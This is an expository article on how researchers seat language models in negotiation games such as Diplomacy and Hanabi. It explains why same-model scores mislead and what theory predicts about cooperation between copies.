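# Same-Model and Mixed-Model Populations in Language-Model Negotiation Games

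## Negotiation games and who fills the seats

In a negotiation game, players exchange offers, promises or threats, and each player's result depends partly on what the others agree to do. Economists have long used such games to study how people bargain, and AI researchers now use them to test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. One reason is that a model may have seen a fixed exam's questions during training, whereas the course of a negotiation depends on an opponent's replies. The test also gets harder as the opponents improve. Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations*, were early to make this argument.

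In one of their games, a landlord and a tenant negotiate a rental agreement. Each has a payoff table that lists the possible terms and the points each term is worth. The payoffs are private, so each player can only guess what the other would accept. If they fail to agree, both score zero. This score is their outside option, which is what a player gets by walking away. In other games the two sides have different outside options, as when a job candidate already holds another offer. A player with a good outside option can reject more deals without ending up worse off.

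Promises in these games are often "cheap talk", the game theorists' term for messages that are free to send and bind nobody. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) notes that such messages can change outcomes even among perfectly rational players, for instance by helping a coalition settle on one of several workable plans. Researchers may tell the models that promises aren't binding. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), each player is told that it and its counterpart may both act differently from what they have announced. Other games have binding agreements. In the trading game in *SidConArena* (Feng, Chen and He, 2026), adapted from the board game Sidereal Confluence, players talk freely, but a trade binds both sides once they accept it, so a model's record of keeping trades is very little evidence of whether it keeps its word.

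Most negotiation games are also "mixed-motive", meaning that the players' interests partly coincide and partly conflict, whereas in chess they only conflict. Davidson and colleagues illustrate this with two people sharing a pizza. If Alice and Bob are both hungry, every slice for her is one fewer for him. If both like cheese, they want the same thing and only have to find that out. If Alice is much hungrier and Bob cares mainly about having a thick crust, he can give up slices in return for the crust, and both benefit.

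### Diplomacy

Much of the research uses Diplomacy, a board game Allan Calhamer first published in 1959. Seven players each run one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War. The map has 34 supply centers, each of which sustains one army or fleet, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. Before every turn the players talk, usually in private, and may say anything. Under the official rules, in Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), no conversation or written agreement is binding. After talking, players write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once, so nobody can wait to see whether an ally has kept a promise. There are no dice. All units have the same strength and a province holds only one, so a unit cannot push another out without support from a second unit. The second unit, which may belong to another player, gives up its own move to add its strength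 to the first. Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008) describes support as the most critical rule in the game. Everyone starts with three or four units. A lone player often has too few to support his own attacks, as *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (2015) points out, so hardly anyone gets far early on without an ally.

*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles et al., 2020) gives a small example. France orders its army in Paris into Burgundy, and Germany orders its army in Munich to the same place. The two are equally strong, so both bounce back. If France also orders its army in Marseilles to support the move, it wins Burgundy two units to one. Germany cannot prevent this alone, but Italy can by attacking Marseilles from Piedmont, which cuts the support and restores the standoff. Germany therefore depends on Italy, which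 may already have promised France not to move.

Players call the version of Diplomacy with private messages "full-press". In "no-press" Diplomacy they send no messages, but the game is otherwise the same (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022, *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*). Any effect of the messages has to show up in the players' orders.

Many games end in a draw because the survivors combine to keep a leader from reaching 18 centers. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) describes the two most common ways to score a draw. Draw-size scoring splits the win equally among the survivors. Sum-of-squares scoring gives each player the square of its center count, divided by the sum of everyone's squares. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centers would each get a third under the first rule, but about 0.66, 0.23 and 0.11 under the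 second, which leaves a trailing player much less reason to accept the draw. The scores add up to one win under both rules, so cooperation cannot raise the total, although any two players can gain together at the expense of the other five.

### How a language model becomes a player

Because a language model takes in and produces text, researchers connect it to a board game through a program usually called a harness. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes a harness that lets general-purpose models play full-press Diplomacy without special training. Each turn, the harness gives the model a prompt containing instructions and a written description of where the units stand, who owns which centers, and which enemies are near each unit. The prompt also includes the player's goals, its current view of each rival (from "enemy" to "ally"), a private diary, and the orders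 from earlier turns. The model writes messages, which the harness delivers. The harness then lists every legal move, and the model replies with its orders. If a reply takes more than 30 seconds or makes no sense, the harness prompts the model again. If that also fails, the harness defaults to holding position or staying silent. Even with this help, the game engine rejected roughly 6 to 14 percent of the models' orders, so some apparently odd diplomacy in these games may come from mistakes in writing orders.

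A model's reply usually involves chance. Given a prompt, the model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software draws one, appends it, and repeats until the message is complete. Researchers can adjust how strongly the draw favors the most likely pieces. *Skill Issue* (2026), which tests whether a model plays equally well in different languages, uses settings that encourage variety so that hundreds of games between copies of one model do not all unfold the same way.

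In game theory, a policy is the rule, possibly random, that a player uses to turn what it sees into messages and moves. One model with one prompt is one policy. If the harness seats the same model as both France and Germany, it runs two separate instances. Each reads only its own messages and keeps a private diary, and the software makes separate random draws for each. The rules treat them as two players, and one can deceive the other. But unlike any two people in a seven-player human game, they share a policy. If the French instance had received the German instance's text, it would have given each possible reply exactly the same probability as the German instance did.

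Under this definition, two seats with the same model but different standing instructions hold two policies, even if a results table lists them under one name. When Duffy and colleagues rewrote their instructions to encourage attack, the share of orders in which the model Mistral-Small held position fell from 58.9 percent to 24.1 percent, with no further training. Telling one instance that it is France and another that it is Germany does not give them different policies, because the assigned country is part of what each player sees.

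### What a deal is worth

To compare negotiations, researchers need to separate how much a deal is worth from who gets it. Let u_i be the value of a deal to party i, and b_i the value of that party's outside option. The party's surplus is what the deal adds:

s_i = u_i − b_i

The total gain is the sum of the surpluses, P = Σ s_i, and party i's share is s_i / P. This notation follows *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026).

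Take a firm and a candidate who are negotiating a job offer. The firm could hire someone else, which it values at 40 points. The candidate has another offer, worth 50. Three contracts are on the table:

| Contract | Value to firm | Value to candidate | Firm's surplus | Candidate's surplus | Total gain | Firm's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary 100,000, office work | 70 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 75% |
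| Salary 100,000, home working | 65 | 85 | 25 | 35 | 60 | 42% |
| Salary 90,000, home working | 75 | 75 | 35 | 25 | 60 | 58% |

Adding home working takes 5 points from the firm and gives the candidate 25, so the total gain rises from 40 to 60, which is value creation. The pay cut then moves 10 points from the candidate to the firm without changing the total, which is value claiming. A good negotiator does both, but a side's surplus and its share of the total can move in opposite directions. Between the first contract and the last, the firm's surplus rises from 30 points to 35 while its share drops from 75 to 58 percent. A ranking by share alone would therefore give its negotiator a lower score for a better deal. If the talks fail, both sides take their outside options, both surpluses are zero, and there is no share to report.

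The formulas extend to any number of parties, but they suit some games less well. In Diplomacy, the scores always add up to one win, so the seven players' total gain cannot grow. Researchers count supply centers, survival or wins instead.

### Four ways to fill the seats

Whatever a study measures, it needs a seat plan, which is the rule that assigns players to seats in each game. Most studies use some version of these four plans.

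| Seat plan | Who plays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All seats one model | Separate instances of one model take every seat | Feng and colleagues let one model run every species in their trading economy |
| Two models, roles swapped | Two models negotiate, then change places | Davidson and colleagues have each model play both sides of a negotiation |
| One focal model among others | The model under study takes one seat and other models take the rest | Duffy and colleagues seat the tested model as France against six copies of Devstral-Small |
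| People and models together | At least one person and one model share a game | A business student negotiates a job offer with a model |

The first plan produces a same-model game, which papers also call self-play, mirror-play or a homogeneous game. It needs no outside opponents, and it can show whether a group of copies reaches agreement and how much value the group creates. It cannot show whether the model wins more often than other models would, because every player is a copy of it. In Diplomacy, seven copies of a model will average one-seventh of a win each, however strong the model is. In their same-model games, Davidson and colleagues therefore looked mainly at agreement rates and at how well the copies used chances to cooperate.

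The other model-only plans produce cross-model games, or "cross-play". The seats in a game are seldom equal. A landlord may have more bargaining power than a tenant, and the side that speaks first can anchor the talks around its own figure. Davidson and colleagues therefore had each model take both sides and both starting positions, and averaged the results. A full rotation through seven unequal powers requires far more games, so Duffy and colleagues always gave the tested model the same country, France. This makes the comparison between models fair, but only for play as France.

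A focal model is the model researchers want to draw a conclusion about, and the other players are its background population. Background populations can vary considerably within the third plan. A model that faces six copies of Devstral-Small, for example, meets only one other policy. In a second set of games, Feng and colleagues instead assigned different models to the species at random and rated each model on its results. He, Zhou and Sap (2026) went further in *SocialGym*, a collection of 22 social games, and excluded same-model games from their tournament. In games where every player competes alone, each seat goes to a different model, and each model takes a turn as the focal one. In team games, one model fills every seat on a team and another model fills the opposing team, so only a player's teammates are copies of it.

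People can join any of these arrangements if the harness allows it. Feng and colleagues, for example, built a web page that gives a person the same information and actions as a model. A mixed population is a pool with more than one kind of player, whether different models or models and people.

### Two meanings of "self-play"

The word "self-play" causes some confusion because it also refers to a training method. A system plays copies of itself, developers use the results to change its policy, and the improved version then plays copies of itself again. Anthony and colleagues trained Diplomacy agents this way. They searched for moves that would beat the current policy, generated games with the improved player in the seats, and fitted a new policy to those games. Developers can train language models the same way. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) compares several such methods on games that include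 a negotiation over five resources with private valuations.

A same-model game used as a test measures the model without changing it, and the model may never have played the game before. A study can also train models through self-play and then test them against a different model. *Breaking the Impasse* trains models against themselves, but their test opponents include Google's Gemini. Training does not have to change a model's weights. In work by He and colleagues, models reflected on games against themselves and wrote strategy playbooks, with mixed results. From here on, "self-play training" means the process that improves a policy, and "same-model game" means the test.

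### What a result can say about one model

A player's score depends on how the other players behave. Kramár and colleagues showed this with Diplomacy agents that were not language models and that negotiated through a simple protocol for agreeing on moves. Some of these agents, the "deviators", made agreements and then broke them when doing so helped them. Among peers that always kept their agreements, even simple deviators won almost three times as often as the others. When most of the other players retaliated against broken agreements, simple deviators won less often than agents that kept their agreements. Either set of games alone would therefore have given a misleading picture of how well deviation works.

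V(A | B) is the average score of policy A against background population B. A same-model game measures V(A | copies of A). Comparing models A and C in such games therefore means comparing V(A | copies of A) with V(C | copies of C), which differ in both the player and the background population. Davidson and colleagues noted that this could bias the comparison in either direction, because a cooperative model may look better among copies of itself than it would among players who exploit it, while a model that does badly against itself may still beat weaker opponents.

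The difficulty is greater for claims about alliances. Coalition-building ability here means how far a player's proposals and conduct cause others, who are free to refuse, to act in ways that help it. Suppose seven copies of a model form stable alliances and keep their promises. The proposals may have been persuasive, or the copies may have been disposed to accept almost any proposal of that kind, since the same policy produced both the offer and the reply. If a result always depends on who else was playing, it is unclear what the result shows about any one model.

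## What theory predicts when every seat holds the same policy

In a same-model game, some scores can be worked out by arithmetic before any experiment is run, and others combine several of the model's traits into one number. Copies may also cooperate for reasons that no longer apply when a different model takes one of the seats.

### Why copies average one-seventh

Let x_1 to x_7 be the seven players' scores in a game of Diplomacy. Under both of the usual scoring rules the players share one win, so

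x_1 + x_2 + … + x_7 = 1

and the average score is 1/7, or about 14.3 percent. This is true of every single game, so playing more games adds nothing. When one copy of a model outwits another, the model gains in one seat what it loses in the other, so mean scores from same-model games cannot rank models.

The same figure is informative when the policies differ. Researchers often seat one agent against six copies of another. As *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* points out, an agent identical to its six opponents should average 1/7 in this test, so a higher score indicates strength. The agent in that paper averaged 26.6 percent in 116 anonymous games against people. In *No Press Diplomacy* (2019), an agent that had gone through self-play training won 14.0 percent of 1,000 games against six copies of the version without it. This result is close to 1/7, but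 it was not guaranteed, because the two policies differed, and so it shows how they compare.

The 1/7 is an average over all seven seats, and some seats are better than others. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) therefore adjusts its player ratings for the assigned country. Same-model games measure this imbalance well because the players don't differ in skill. Suppose that copies of a model average 0.20 as France and 0.08 as Austria. A study that always seats its focal model as France against six copies of that model should compare the result with 0.20. A score of 0.18 would be above 1/7 but below the background model's own average from the same seat.

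Other measurements can vary because they have no fixed total. Seven players form 21 pairs, and any number of those pairs could be allies. Duffy and colleagues score the players' views of one another after each round of negotiation, from −2 for an enemy to 2 for an ally, so researchers can count alliances as they form and dissolve. They can also count how many promises the players keep. If copies of one model keep 90 percent of their promises and copies of another keep 60 percent, the two groups differ, even though both average 1/7.

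Another option is to change the game so that the total can grow. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) does this with a small change to the rules. Each winter, a player earns points equal to its supply centers minus its military units, so a country with five centers and two units earns three points. The game ends after a fixed number of years with no winner, and each player tries to collect as many points as it can. All seven can now do better by disarming together, although a disarmed country is a tempting target. The paper scored each group of copies by the product of the players' points, which falls sharply if even one player does badly. Groups of GPT-4 copies and of Claude 2.0 copies beat a group that moved at random, mostly by disarming together. But when the researchers gave one or two seats to players designed to take advantage of the others, most of the models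 were highly exploitable. The same-model score, though a fair measure of how well a group of copies did together, was therefore a poor guide to how one of them would do among other players.

### Three unknowns in one score

Two-player negotiations make it easier to see what a same-model score combines. Let u_ij be the average payoff to model i when its partner is model j. It can be written as

u_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + g_ij

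Here μ is the average over all pairings. The term a_i is how much more or less than average model i gets for itself, whoever the partner is, and b_j is how much more or less than average model j's partners get. The remainder, g_ij, is specific to the pairing. Psychologists use the same breakdown, called the Social Relations Model, to study how people treat each other. Kenny's *Mathematics of the SRM* illustrates it with a table in which each of six people interacts with the other five. The diagonal is blank because nobody interacts with themselves.

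A language model can, and a same-model game fills in exactly that diagonal:

u_ii = μ + a_i + b_i + g_ii

One number now contains three unknown traits of the model. Playing more games makes the number more precise without separating them.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. In it, μ is 50 and there are no pairing effects. Model A is soft. It gets 10 points less than average (a = −10), and its partners get 20 more (b = +20). Model B is average in both respects. Model C is tough, with a = +10 and b = −20. Each cell gives the row model's payoff.

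| | Partner is A | Partner is B | Partner is C | Average against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **60** | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| Model B | 70 | **50** | 30 | 50 |
| Model C | 80 | 60 | **40** | 70 |

A has the highest same-model score (in bold), followed by B and then C. Against other models, the order is reversed. A does well with its copy because the copy's generosity outweighs A's weakness at getting things for itself. A does worse among other models because it still has that weakness but no longer has a generous partner.

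A smaller problem is that the last column puts neighboring models 20 points apart, although their values of a differ by only 10. C looks especially good partly because it is the only one of the three that never faces C. Comparing the models against the same partner avoids this. With B as the partner, they get 40, 50 and 60. Kenny uses special formulas to correct for the blank diagonal when he estimates each person's effect.

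The diagonal is useful, for example, to a company that plans to run one model on both sides of every negotiation. It shows that two copies of A earn 120 points between them, while two copies of C earn 80. It is a poor measure of how A would do against somebody else's model.

Suppose that copies of B also share a way of dividing things up, which earns each of them 25 extra points. B's same-model score rises to 75, the best of the three, and its results against A and C stay the same. This bonus appears only in same-model games, but those games alone are not enough to separate it from μ, a and b. Researchers who ran both kinds of game could estimate μ, a and b from the games between different models, predict a score of 50 for two copies of B, and attribute the other 25 points to g.

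The formula describes interactions between pairs of players. In a game with more players, what France gets from Germany may depend on whether Italy has joined them, so a full account of Diplomacy would also need terms for larger groups.

The size of these terms depends on the game. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) reports on 15 language-model agents playing a game in which a "requester" tries to raise money from a "holder", who starts with $100 and is told to keep as much as possible. Every agent met every other agent in both roles, over 1,049 games. The holder's identity explained about 47 percent of the variation in how much money changed hands, the requester's identity 2 percent, and the particular pairing about 3 percent. Excluding three holders that almost never gave anything and two agents the researchers had trained to persuade narrowed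 the gap to 22 percent for the holder and 4 percent for the requester. The game also favors the holder, who has nothing to gain from a deal, so the balance may be different in games where both sides have something to offer.

A further test by Sadab and colleagues comes close to demonstrating that same-model scores can overstate a model's skill at raising money. When a small untrained model played both roles, the holder gave away 90.6 percent of the money. When the researchers replaced the holder with a version of the model that they had trained to imitate two very stubborn holders, the same requester got nothing.

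### Copies in a prisoner's dilemma

So far, this section has treated the copies as strangers who happen to behave alike. Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that similarity is itself a reason to cooperate. The standard test case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is your payoff.

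| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gets you 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defection therefore "dominates", meaning it is better whatever the other player does. Yet two players who follow this reasoning get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

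Hofstadter (1985) argued in *Metamagical Themas* that this reasoning overlooks that, if the dilemma has a rational choice, two rational players who face the same situation will both make it. Similarly, two people who correctly divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, although neither influences the other. The only possible outcomes are then 3 each and 1 each, so the players should cooperate. Hofstadter called players "superrational" if they reason this way and count on the others to do the same. He tried the idea on 20 friends, whose single choice would count against each of the other 19, and 14 of them defected.

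The argument doesn't require perfect likeness. Let q be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as you, whichever choice that is. If you treat your own choice as evidence about the other's, cooperating is worth

3q + 0(1 − q) = 3q

and defecting is worth

1q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q

Cooperation has the higher expected payoff when 3q > 5 − 4q, which means q > 5/7, or about 71 percent. At q = 0.9, the expected payoff is 2.7 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting. At q = 0.6, it is 1.8 for cooperating and 2.6 for defecting.

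The threshold depends on the payoffs. *The effect of similarity perceptions on human cooperation and confrontation* (Fischer and Savranevski, 2023) gives the general formula (T − S)/(T − S + R − P), where T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, and S for cooperating against a defector. In the philosopha David Lewis's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player can take $1,000, and each receives $1 million if the other player does not take theirs. The threshold there is 0.5005, barely above chance.

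*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) argues that the dilemma is the same problem as a well-known puzzle in which a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects you to turn down a visible $1,000. Lewis would have taken the $1,000, because by the time you choose, your choice can't affect what is in the box. It can't affect what the other prisoner does either, so you are better off defecting, however alike the two of you are and however certain you are of deciding alike. If q is high, you can predict what the other player is probably doing, but on this view you can't change it. Lewis's position is called causal decision theory, and the view that counts your choice as evidence is called evidential decision theory. Philosophers still disagree about which is right.

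Language models add a complication because two copies draw their replies separately. Hofstadter calculated that if each cooperates with probability p, each has an expected payoff of 1 + 3p − p², which rises from 1 at p = 0 to 3 at p = 1. Anyone choosing p for both copies should therefore choose p = 1. But once p is fixed and known, one copy's draw has no bearing on the other's. At p = 0.9, the copies make the same choice in 82 percent of games, well above 5/7. But the other copy cooperates 90 percent of the time whatever the first one does, so the expected payoff is 2.7 for cooperating and 4.6 for defecting. A high rate of matching choices in game records is therefore not the q of the earlier calculation. One copy's choice is evidence about the other's only to the extent that p is uncertain given the information that copy has.

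### Cooperation that doesn't depend on the dispute

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2023) avoids the disagreement by modelling an earlier decision, in which two people each choose a policy to play on their behalf. Before acting, each policy observes a noisy measure of how different the two policies are. It can then follow a rule such as "cooperate if the measured difference is at most θ, and otherwise defect". Changing your policy changes what the other policy observes, so your choice affects what the other side does. Even someone who agrees with Lewis can therefore have a reason to choose a cooperative policy.

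In one of their examples, mutual cooperation pays 3, defecting against a cooperator pays 4, mutual defection pays 1, and cooperating against a defector pays 0. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1. If both players set θ = 1, both always cooperate. Suppose one of them tries to gain an edge by lowering θ to 0.9:

1. The gap between the thresholds is now 0.1, so each policy observes a number between 0.1 and 1.1.
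2. The policy with the lower threshold cooperates when the number is at most 0.9, which happens 80 percent of the time. Each defection earns its owner 1 extra point, for an average gain of 0.2.
3. The other policy cooperates when the number is at most 1, which happens 90 percent of the time. Each lost act of cooperation costs the first player 3 points, for an average loss of 0.3.

A player who makes this change loses more than it gains, so neither player has a reason to move away from θ = 1, which makes it an equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for both policies to always defect, because neither player can gain by changing its policy alone. When Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of randomly initialized neural networks to respond to each other in a more complex version of the game, the networks generally ended up defecting. They reached partial cooperation in 26 of 28 runs, but only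 after preliminary training that rewarded each network for doing well against both its own copy and random opponents.

A more recent proposal, in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), works with actions instead of policies. It supposes that if one player switches strategy, a similar player will make the same switch with probability b and otherwise keep its current strategy. At b = 0 this is ordinary game theory, in which each player assumes that the others won't change strategy. At b = 1 the players are exact copies and should choose whatever is best if everyone does it. With the payoffs in the table above, a player who considers switching from mutual cooperation to defection expects 5 − 4b instead of 3, so the switch is unattractive when b is above 1/2. The earlier threshold was 5/7 because that calculation assumed that a partner who doesn't match you does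 the opposite, even when you cooperate. How similar players must be to cooperate thus depends on what they expect a partner who doesn't match them to do. Kundu and colleagues present their theory as a description of how models reason, and note that a follower of causal decision theory would still defect.

None of this implies that seven copies playing Diplomacy will trust each other because they are copies. The players have to know or suspect that they are alike, and many studies don't tell them. Negotiation games also usually last many turns, so a player may keep a promise because it fears retaliation. And in Diplomacy the copies have no joint gain available, since they average 1/7 whatever they do. Superrational reasoning could at most help some of them at the expense of the rest.

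Models also do not cooperate by default. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde reports on six language models that played one another in one-shot dilemmas, with nothing in the rules to encourage cooperation. They averaged 0.072 on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

### Conventions that copies share

Copies have a more mundane advantage in games with several equally good ways to coordinate. Say two companies' purchasing agents have agreed on a deal, and each must enter the price in its own system, either with or without tax. If the entries match, the deal goes through and each side gets 10 points. Otherwise, the deal fails and both get nothing.

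Model A always includes the tax and model B always leaves it out. Two copies of A earn 10 points each, as do two copies of B, but when A plays B, both earn nothing. In a market where 30 percent of the agents include the tax, A will average 3 points and B will average 7. B scores higher because its habit is more common there, not because it negotiates better. If 70 percent included the tax, the scores would be swapped. Both models get perfect scores in same-model games, which require no skill at adapting to a partner.

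Sharing a policy helps players match only if the policy favors one choice. Two copies of a model that includes the tax half the time would match in half their games and average 5 points.

Self-play training can make this problem worse, because it rewards a system for suiting its own copies. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. A system that trains with itself will settle on one of the nine and score 1.0. Another system, trained separately, will probably settle on a different one, so their expected score together is only about 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the only one that stands out, so two unfamiliar players who both look for something to agree on can find it. Choosing that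 lever is the best policy with an unfamiliar partner, but it would rank last on a same-model score. Hu and colleagues also found a similar problem in the card game Hanabi.

Similarity between players can also hurt them. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) contrasts games in which two players must pick the same option with games in which they must pick different ones. With n options, a player who picks at random has a 1/n chance of success in the first kind of game and an (n − 1)/n chance in the second, whatever the other player does. With ten options, those chances are 10 percent and 90 percent. Two copies that always pick the same favorite would succeed every time in the first kind of game and never in the second. Diplomacy involves both problems, because allies need to choose the same target but avoid sending their armies into the same empty province.

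Mukobi and colleagues analyzed a simplified version of Welfare Diplomacy in which the players can all disarm at the end of the first year, the second, or almost any later year. Each of these plans is an equilibrium if the players threaten to punish anyone who breaks it. The earlier they all disarm, the better off everyone is. Copies of the same model might all expect to disarm in the first year, and a newcomer who expects to wait until the third would look aggressive to them. A newcomer who disarms early among players who wait could lose its centers. In a version where two players border the same unclaimed center, they also disagree about which plan is best, since only one of them can have the center.

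Messages can solve many of these problems, because players can discuss which plan to follow. But they may misunderstand each other. One model might treat "I'll support you if I can" as a promise, and another might treat it as a polite no.

### Three causes of apparent trust

Suppose now that copies of a model accept 90 percent of each other's proposals for an alliance. They could have three quite different reasons:

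- **Shared habits.** The copies make proposals of the sort that they themselves tend to accept, and understand them in the same way. They need not know that they are copies.
- **Reasoning about similarity.** Each player believes that the other thinks as it does, and expects the other to keep its word if it does so itself.
- **A general disposition to agree.** The model says yes to almost anyone.

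These explanations predict different results when researchers change the partner, or change only what they tell the model about the partner. The acceptance rates below are invented, and each row assumes only one cause.

| Cause | Partner is a copy, and the model is told so | Partner is another model, and the model is told so | Partner is a copy, but the model is told that it is another model |
|---|---|---|---|
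| Shared habits | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Reasoning about similarity | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| General disposition to agree | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The first column is the same in every row, so games between copies can't distinguish the three explanations. Games with other models separate the disposition to agree from the other two. Separating habits from reasoning requires changing what the model believes about its partner, which Ballestero et al. and Kundu et al. have both tried. Real models may combine all three, in which case their rates would fall in between.

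In the earlier formula, shared habits and reasoning about similarity both appear in g_ii, the bonus for meeting a copy. A disposition to agree mostly raises b_i, what partners get from the model. Psychologists make the same distinction about people. *Social Relations Modeling Information* (Kenny, 1998) separates a person's general tendency to trust others from any special trust she has in one of them.

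Ordinary training can produce the disposition to agree by accident. Sadab and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 8,000 conversations in which the assistant was always the one persuading, so it saw almost no examples of someone turning down a request. When it then played the holder against the same kinds of opponents as before, it gave away 84 percent of its money, compared with 12 percent for the original model. Its chance of conceding something in its first reply rose from 14 percent to 71 percent. None of its opponents was a copy of it, but copies of such a model would find almost any proposal persuasive.

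## Agents trained by self-play meet unfamiliar partners

Before developers trained chatbots through self-play, researchers had tested how agents trained this way play with agents or people they hadn't trained with. They mainly used the card game Hanabi, in which all players are on one team, and no-press Diplomacy, in which players compete.

### Private signals in Hanabi

Hanabi players hold their cards facing outward, so each sees everyone's cards except their own. Together they try to play cards of five colors, each in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Three wrong plays end the game. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use one of the team's limited hints to tell a teammate which of their cards have a certain color or number.

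Hints are scarce, so a team can score better if its hints carry extra meaning. Suppose that early in training an agent happens to hint "blue" slightly more often when its partner should discard their first card. The partner is a copy that learns from the same games, so it starts to discard that card a little more often after the hint. The team then scores better, which strengthens both habits until "blue" means "discard your first card". "Red" would have worked just as well, and a second training run may settle on that instead. Hu and colleagues found such a mismatch between agents from separate runs. One agent hinted a certain color to get its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second.

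They called their remedy "other-play". Let J(π, π′) be the team's expected score when one player uses policy π and the other uses π′. Ordinary self-play maximizes J(π, π), while other-play maximizes the average of J(π, φ(π)) over random relabelings φ that leave the game unchanged. In Hanabi, φ shuffles the color names anew for each training game, so one player's blue may be the other's red. A private meaning for "blue" is then useless, because the partner sees the hint as a different color from one game to the next.

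Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, varying the random seed and network design, then paired agents trained by the same method. In two of the methods, agents also learned to predict whether their own cards were safe to play or discard.

| Training method | Average score with own copy | Average score with the other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with color shuffling | 23.93 | 15.32 |
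| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The agents' scores with copies of themselves are almost identical across methods, so these scores don't show that one method produces agents that can hardly play with anyone else. Color shuffling helped a lot, but card prediction alone helped slightly more. Shuffling also can't remove every private signal. One agent used a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colors are named.

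Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with the best agent trained with both additions and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so that score was a poor guide to how well it would do with people. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) returns to this kind of test and examines how robust such training methods are to implementation details.

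Other-play also requires someone to list the game's symmetries in advance, and finding them in a new game is computationally hard. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by training policies at successive levels, each of which learns to respond to the one below it. Hu and colleagues had tried a similar idea without success. Cui and colleagues trained all the levels at the same time, and their agents did about as well as those from earlier methods when paired with unfamiliar partners, including a program that imitates human players.

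### Incompatible ways to play Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, an order to support an ally's attack works only if it matches the attack exactly. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA through self-play with no human data. They then tested one agent against six copies of another, and repeated the test with the roles reversed. One opponent, SearchBot, combines search with networks trained on human games. A third agent began by imitating human players and improved through self-play. A lone agent as strong as its six opponents would average one-seventh of the total score, or about 14.3 percent.

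| Lone agent | Six opponents | Lone agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Human-start agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-start agent | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-start agent | 2.2% |

A lone DORA scored below par against six SearchBots, and a lone SearchBot scored below par against six DORAs, so a difference in strength alone does not explain the results. The two DORA runs are even clearer evidence, because they used the same method and differed only in their random seed. Playing as the lone agent is not a handicap in itself, since the human-start agent scored 36.3 percent in that position.

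Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that the groups had probably settled into different equilibria, like the purchasing agents, some of whom enter prices with tax and others without. Even an agent that calculates well will fail if it is used to attacking a neighbor from the north and joins a group that always attacks from the south.

The same method did very well in a two-player version of the game, in which France fights Austria and there is nobody to ally with. DORA took 87 percent of the points in 26 games against top human players of that version. Self-play training could produce a skilled player, but it ran into trouble when success depended on what other players expected.

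### Keeping self-play close to human play

Starting from human play isn't enough to prepare an agent for unfamiliar partners. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, an agent that started from human games and then trained freely against itself drifted away from human moves. It averaged 15 percent in games against a varied pool of other agents, barely more than DORA's 13 percent.

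The researchers' own agent, Diplodocus, pays a penalty throughout training for departing from human play. It values a way of choosing moves at

u − λD

where u is the expected result of the game and D measures how far the agent's move probabilities are from those of a network that imitates people. With a large λ, the agent plays much like a person. With λ near zero, it cares only about the result. Diplodocus plans as though the players at the table have a range of λ values, but mostly uses a very small one for its own moves. It therefore expects fairly human behavior from the others and tries to make the most of it. Two versions of Diplodocus averaged 28 and 29 percent against the pool of agents.

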